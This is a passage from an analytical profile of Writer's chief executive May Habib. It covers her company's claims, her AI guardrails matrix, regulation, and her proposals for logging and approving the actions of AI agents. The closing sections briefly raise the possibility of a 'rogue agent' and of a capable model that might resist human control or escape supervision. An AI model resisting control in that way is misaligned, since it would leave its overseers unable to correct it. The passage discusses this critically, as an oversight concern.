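Writer's claims about customer savings need similar caution. In 2023 Habib cited a study of more than 50 customers in which Writer saved each employee an average of 7.5 hours a week. In the Series C announcement, Writer said customers averaged a ninefold return on their investment. By July 2025, Writer (2025) had changed this to an average return of 333 per cent, with the cost recovered in six months.

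The later figure is much lower, but the two may measure different things. A 333 per cent return means that a customer gains $3.33 for every dollar spent, after subtracting that dollar. "Ninefold" could mean $9 before or after subtracting it, and Writer did not say over how many years. The word "average" is a bigger problem. Contrary Research attributes the same 333 per cent to a study by the research company Forrester, which calculated it over three years for a composite company, an imaginary customer based on the experiences of real ones. The figure is therefore a modelled result, not the average return that Writer's customers actually earned.

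### Habib as chief executive

In Writer's early years, Habib ran sales and marketing, and AlShikh ran product development. They began to add other senior managers in 2023, when Kevin Chung became chief strategy officer and Andrew Racine chief marketing officer. In March 2025, Writer opened offices in Singapore, Dublin, Chicago and Austin, adding to those in San Francisco, New York and London. By July it had more than 400 employees and had hired Jevan Soo Lenox, previously at Square and Stitch Fix, as its first chief people officer.

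In January 2026, Mina Alaghband, a former partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, became Writer's first chief customer officer. *Agent of Change*, a feature in Inc. (McGirt, 2026), reported that Habib had hoped to recruit her for most of a decade. In February, Writer made Brian O'Reilly its first chief operating officer. He had led the company's international expansion since 2024 and now had to coordinate product, sales, marketing and customer support.

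Alaghband's job shows how much human work goes into selling AI agents. She took charge of consultants, staff who help customers' employees adopt the product, and "forward-deployed" engineers, who work directly with customers to fit the software to their systems. Habib had seen the need for a large services arm as a drawback of localization, but Writer now has a services arm too. This may well be why customers stay and spend more, but it also makes growth more expensive, because each big new customer needs people as well as software. A price of 40 times revenue is easier to justify for a company that can add customers at little extra cost.

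Habib remains chief executive, with AlShikh as chief technology officer. She now lives in London, although the headquarters are still in San Francisco. When McGirt visited the London office in early January 2026, Habib told her, "Twenty twenty-six is going to be our year."

### Awards and profiles

Arabian Business listed Habib in 2015 and 2016, during her time at Qordoba. Inc. gave her a Female Founder award in 2023, and the World Economic Forum chose her for Young Global Leaders, its leadership programme for people under 40. YesPress dates that selection to 2024. The Forum also mentions her fellowship in the Aspen Global Leadership Network and says Worth magazine named her one of its Groundbreaking Women for 2025.

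According to YesPress, Writer itself made the Forbes AI 50, a list of promising private AI companies, in 2023 and 2025, and the 2025 CNBC Disruptor 50, a list of private companies that CNBC expects to change their industries. Slush, a technology conference where Habib spoke, included the Forbes listing among her personal awards, but it belongs to Writer. Editors and judges choose the companies on lists like these, so a place on one shows that a company has impressed them, which is much weaker evidence than audited accounts.

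Magazine profiles have added some detail about Habib's earlier career, along with new discrepancies. In *Working AI*, published in Forbes, Shrivastava and Schwab (2025) described her pitching Qordoba's software to Visa in 2016, when she had just moved from Dubai to San Francisco. Qordoba's headquarters had been in San Francisco since at least 2015, so the company may have moved before she did. In her Series B post, Habib wrote that she met AlShikh in 2013, the least likely of the reported dates.

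## Habib's views on guardrails and regulation

Habib's fullest account of guardrails is her Fortune commentary of 29 May 2024, *I've read over 100 AI requests for proposals from major companies* (Habib, 2024), which draws on documents in which large companies invite vendors to bid for contracts. By then she used guardrails to mean any rule, check or duty that limits what an AI system may produce or do, or how people use it. This covers much more than the wording checker of 2018.

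She took sample questions from the requests without saying how often each came up, so the commentary is good evidence of what some careful buyers ask but not of what is typical among buyers.

### Four areas and three parties

Habib sorted guardrails into four areas of duty.

| Area | Guardrails | Sample question for a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Integrity, origin, privacy, storage, legal compliance | Do you anonymise, encrypt and control access to sensitive data? |
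| Models | Transparency, accuracy, bias, toxicity, misuse | How do you detect and reduce bias, and how do you test for it over time? |
| Systems | Security, reliability, customisation, configuration | Do you practise and measure your response when the system goes down? |
| Operations | Software development, testing, access policies, ethics | Do you define the roles of the people who use or monitor the system? |

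She then made a twelve-box grid by crossing these areas with three responsible parties: vendors, the companies that buy from them, and governments. For each guardrail, she recommends listing the main duties, working out what is at stake, defining what "good" looks like, and choosing a way to measure it.

Habib gave examples for customers and vendors in all four areas, but none for governments. This is a large gap because she thinks governments are ultimately responsible for common rules.

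### Bias in models, worked through

In the box for bias, the customer first asks itself which AI systems affect its decisions, what happens if they are wrong, how much error it can tolerate and how it will keep testing them. It then asks the vendor to describe its methods for finding and reducing bias.

Habib did not say what a good answer would contain, but an invented example can illustrate it. Suppose a bank wants software that reads job applications and recommends people to interview. The bank decides that the main danger is rejecting good candidates because of their sex, so it will accept a gap of at most one percentage point between the recommendation rates for equally qualified men and women. If a vendor replies only that it takes fairness seriously and has a policy on it, the bank can't tell whether the software meets that limit.

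A test on the bank's own applications would be much better evidence. The vendor takes 1,000 old applications and makes two copies of each, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The software recommends 300 of the men's copies and 270 of the women's, a gap of three percentage points. It recommends both copies in 260 pairs, only the man's in 40 and only the woman's in 10. If names made no difference, the 50 pairs with only one copy recommended should divide about evenly, and chance would produce a split as uneven as 40 to 10 less than once in 10,000 tries. The software has failed the test, and the bank can ask the vendor to fix it and run the same test again.

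The Open Contracting Partnership (2026) gives public buyers similar advice. It recommends that they run a paid pilot before full deployment and set their criteria before they read any proposals. If the bank doesn't set its criteria first, it might see a three-point gap and decide that the gap is acceptable.

Swapping names would not reveal whether the software marks down career breaks, which could also disadvantage women. A pass also applies only to the version the bank tested. In 2025 Habib told Runtime that Writer's next innovation would be "self-evolving models", which learn from their mistakes while in use. Customers would have to retest such a model often.

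### Who should make the rules

In 2024, Habib believed that responsibility for a common set of guardrails "ultimately lies with the government". She thought the existing rules were a "rough patchwork" that differed between regions and could not keep up with AI, and that vendors and their customers would have to act themselves until governments did better. She praised President Biden's executive order on AI, the European Union's AI Act, the framework from the American standards agency NIST and the work of Britain's AI Safety Institute. She did not say what the common rules should require or how governments should enforce them.

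President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The rules are still a patchwork across regions, though Europe's are now much firmer.

Tom Siebel, the founder of the software company C3 AI, was more sceptical of regulators than Habib. In the same month as her commentary, Kell (2024) reported that Siebel doubted regulators could tell whether an algorithm was safe by reading it. He preferred legislation, and wanted chief executives to answer for the safety of the AI that their companies make or use. Habib also wanted governments to act, but she divided duties among three parties without saying who is liable when something goes wrong.

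In August 2025 Writer voluntarily signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first signatories. Writer's general counsel, not Habib, explained the decision in *WRITER signs on to the EU's Code of Practice* (Reynolds, 2025), which called for "balanced and practical rules". This position fits Habib's support for common guardrails. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that follow the code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

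A general search for Habib's statements on AI regulation found no position on any particular bill or on catastrophic risk from AI. The search did not cover bills individually, so she may have commented on one.

### Supervising agents

By late 2025 Habib was writing mostly about agents, which Writer had begun to sell. In *The Agentic Compact*, she argued that older frameworks for responsible AI deal with models that produce text or predictions, while agents take action. Ordinary software checklists don't fit either, because they assume that a program follows predictable rules. Her own 2024 matrix has the same gap as the older frameworks, since its sample questions cover privacy, bias, downtime and human roles, but not what an agent may do by itself.

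The Compact has six commitments: containment, transparency, explainability, constant monitoring, training for staff, and human values as the final check. Under containment, Habib asks leaders whether they could tell their board how they would stop a "rogue agent". She also asks who is accountable when an agent makes a mistake, but leaves the answer to each company.

Her article for the World Economic Forum's *How to rebuild the enterprise for the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) is more practical. She wants companies to log what every agent does and why, and to decide which actions an agent can take alone, which need a person's approval and which only people may take. For instance, a customer service agent might look up orders freely, need approval for refunds above $100 and never be allowed to close an account.

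Habib's reason is scale, since she thinks people can watch over five agents but not 500. If 500 agents each took 200 actions a day, and each action took one minute to check, a company would need more than 200 full-time workers to check them. Zach Maybury, the technology chief of the betting company DraftKings, has the same problem. "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops," he said at a conference covered by Fortune (2026).

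This is a strong argument against checking everything by hand, but Habib's alternative has weaknesses too. A log only helps if someone or other software reads it in time. A company also has to guess in advance which actions are dangerous, but an agent can do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless.

Her advice on approvals makes those guesses more important. In *The AI leadership reckoning is here*, Habib (2026) told leaders to remove "approval theater", meaning sign-offs that pass information along without adding judgement. The test is sensible, and she does want people to keep approving some actions. However, a sign-off that looks pointless for years may eventually catch a rare and expensive mistake.

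### Who controls AI inside a company

Habib thinks the heads of business departments should lead the use of AI, and that it "cannot be delegated" to IT. She made this case at the TED AI conference in 2025, VentureBeat reported, arguing that only the people who run a process can say which steps matter. IT still has a large role in her plan, building the "stadium" and writing the rule book, while the business departments design the plays. Web Summit's *AI isn’t failing, organisations are*, an AI-generated summary of a talk she gave in Qatar in 2026, describes the same division of work.

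She opened the TED AI talk by saying that 42 per cent of 800 top executives at Fortune 500 companies had agreed in a survey that AI was tearing their company apart. UNLEASH's *4 in 10 C-Suite executives say tensions over AI are tearing their* describes the survey as one of 1,600 American executives and employees, conducted by Writer and the research agency Workplace Intelligence. The 800 may be the executives in that group, but UNLEASH does not say that they all worked at Fortune 500 companies.

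The survey also doesn't show that IT departments caused the trouble. When Writer published the results in March 2025, Habib blamed scattered products and "IT-built applications developed in a silo", according to BenefitsPRO (2025). Writer sells a single platform that lets business staff build agents, so her diagnosis suits its product. She could still be right that IT staff rarely know a claims process as well as the people who handle claims.

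### Jobs

Habib said at TED AI that "the first rungs on our career ladders are indeed going away," and that she knew this because her company was automating them. She also described people crying in AI workshops because they felt their skills no longer counted, and told leaders to face that fear with a plan.

In the February 2026 commentary, Habib complained that too many leaders focus on job loss, and she proposed redesigning jobs instead. She advised leaders to take a role, remove every task an agent can do, and rebuild the rest around setting direction, making judgements and being accountable for the result. For example, a marketing analyst who spends most of the week collecting data could decide how to spend the advertising budget instead. People would move sideways into new kinds of work rather than up a career ladder.

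That could work well for an analyst who already has a job. It is less clear how anyone would become an analyst, since people often learn judgement by doing the simple tasks that Habib wants to automate. Designing agents may not employ many people either. According to the Web Summit summary, about 4 or 5 per cent of trained employees become really good at designing agents. Others could use agents without designing them, but Habib has not estimated how many such jobs there will be.

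In *Leading through the agentic revolution*, written after the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Habib (2026) also warned that AI could "quietly scale inequity" if leaders did nothing. She gave figures, without a source, suggesting that AI is more likely to disrupt women's jobs and to assist men in theirs. One executive had told her that the men on a team were asking for agents and experimenting while the women waited for instructions. Habib wants leaders to plan deliberately for fair access. Unlike her commentary on guardrails, the article does not propose a role for governments.

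### A vendor's interest in guardrails

Habib's matrix turns broad principles such as fairness into questions that a buyer can put in a contract. But Writer has a commercial interest in what buyers ask. A RAISE Summit speaker biography of Habib lists "customizable AI guardrails" among the company's products, and *AI Vendor Race* (Lee, 2026), a note by the research firm Gartner, advises technology chief executives to build guardrails because they remove buyers' doubts and shorten sales. A vendor that helps write the questions can favour those it answers well. Writer also promotes Habib's later framework. *The agentic AI governance playbook* (WRITER) presents it as an addition to older frameworks.

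In Habib's defence, the questions came from customers, even if she chose which to publish. Organisations that don't sell AI models give similar advice. For example, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and managers, tells companies to decide on guardrails when they buy AI.

Buyers can also ask Writer the same questions. Habib's list includes the origin of data, which is an awkward question for Writer now that Palmyra X6 is built on Z.ai's model. The list also includes security, which she called the "non-negotiable foundation" of the platform in an August 2025 Writer press release. The Hacker News' *Writer AI Flaw Could Let Agent Previews Leak Session Tokens Across Tenants* (July 2026) reported that Writer had fixed a critical flaw that could have exposed customers' accounts and private data.

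### Risks beyond the customer

A bigger problem is that buyers mostly ask about harm to themselves. A bank will want to know about leaks, downtime and biased decisions because they would cost it money. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger plan an attack, or whether a more capable version might resist human control. Habib mentioned misuse, disinformation and deepfakes in 2024, but none of her sample questions deals with them.

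The best reply is that Habib was writing for companies, whose most likely failures are leaks and errors. Protecting everyone else would belong in the column for governments. The EU's code provides some of that protection in its safety and security chapter, which covers large-scale risks from the most advanced models. But Habib left the government column empty, so her matrix offers little help with such risks.

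Habib came closest to discussing highly capable AI in the Runtime interview, where she said she expected companies to have technology "very soon" that knows more than any one person. She called this superintelligence, described it as "controllable", and said people must be able to observe what it does for it to work at scale. Companies have good reason to reject a system they cannot supervise, but supervision protects them only from failures they can see. Habib did not explain how they would control a system that knows more than the people checking it.
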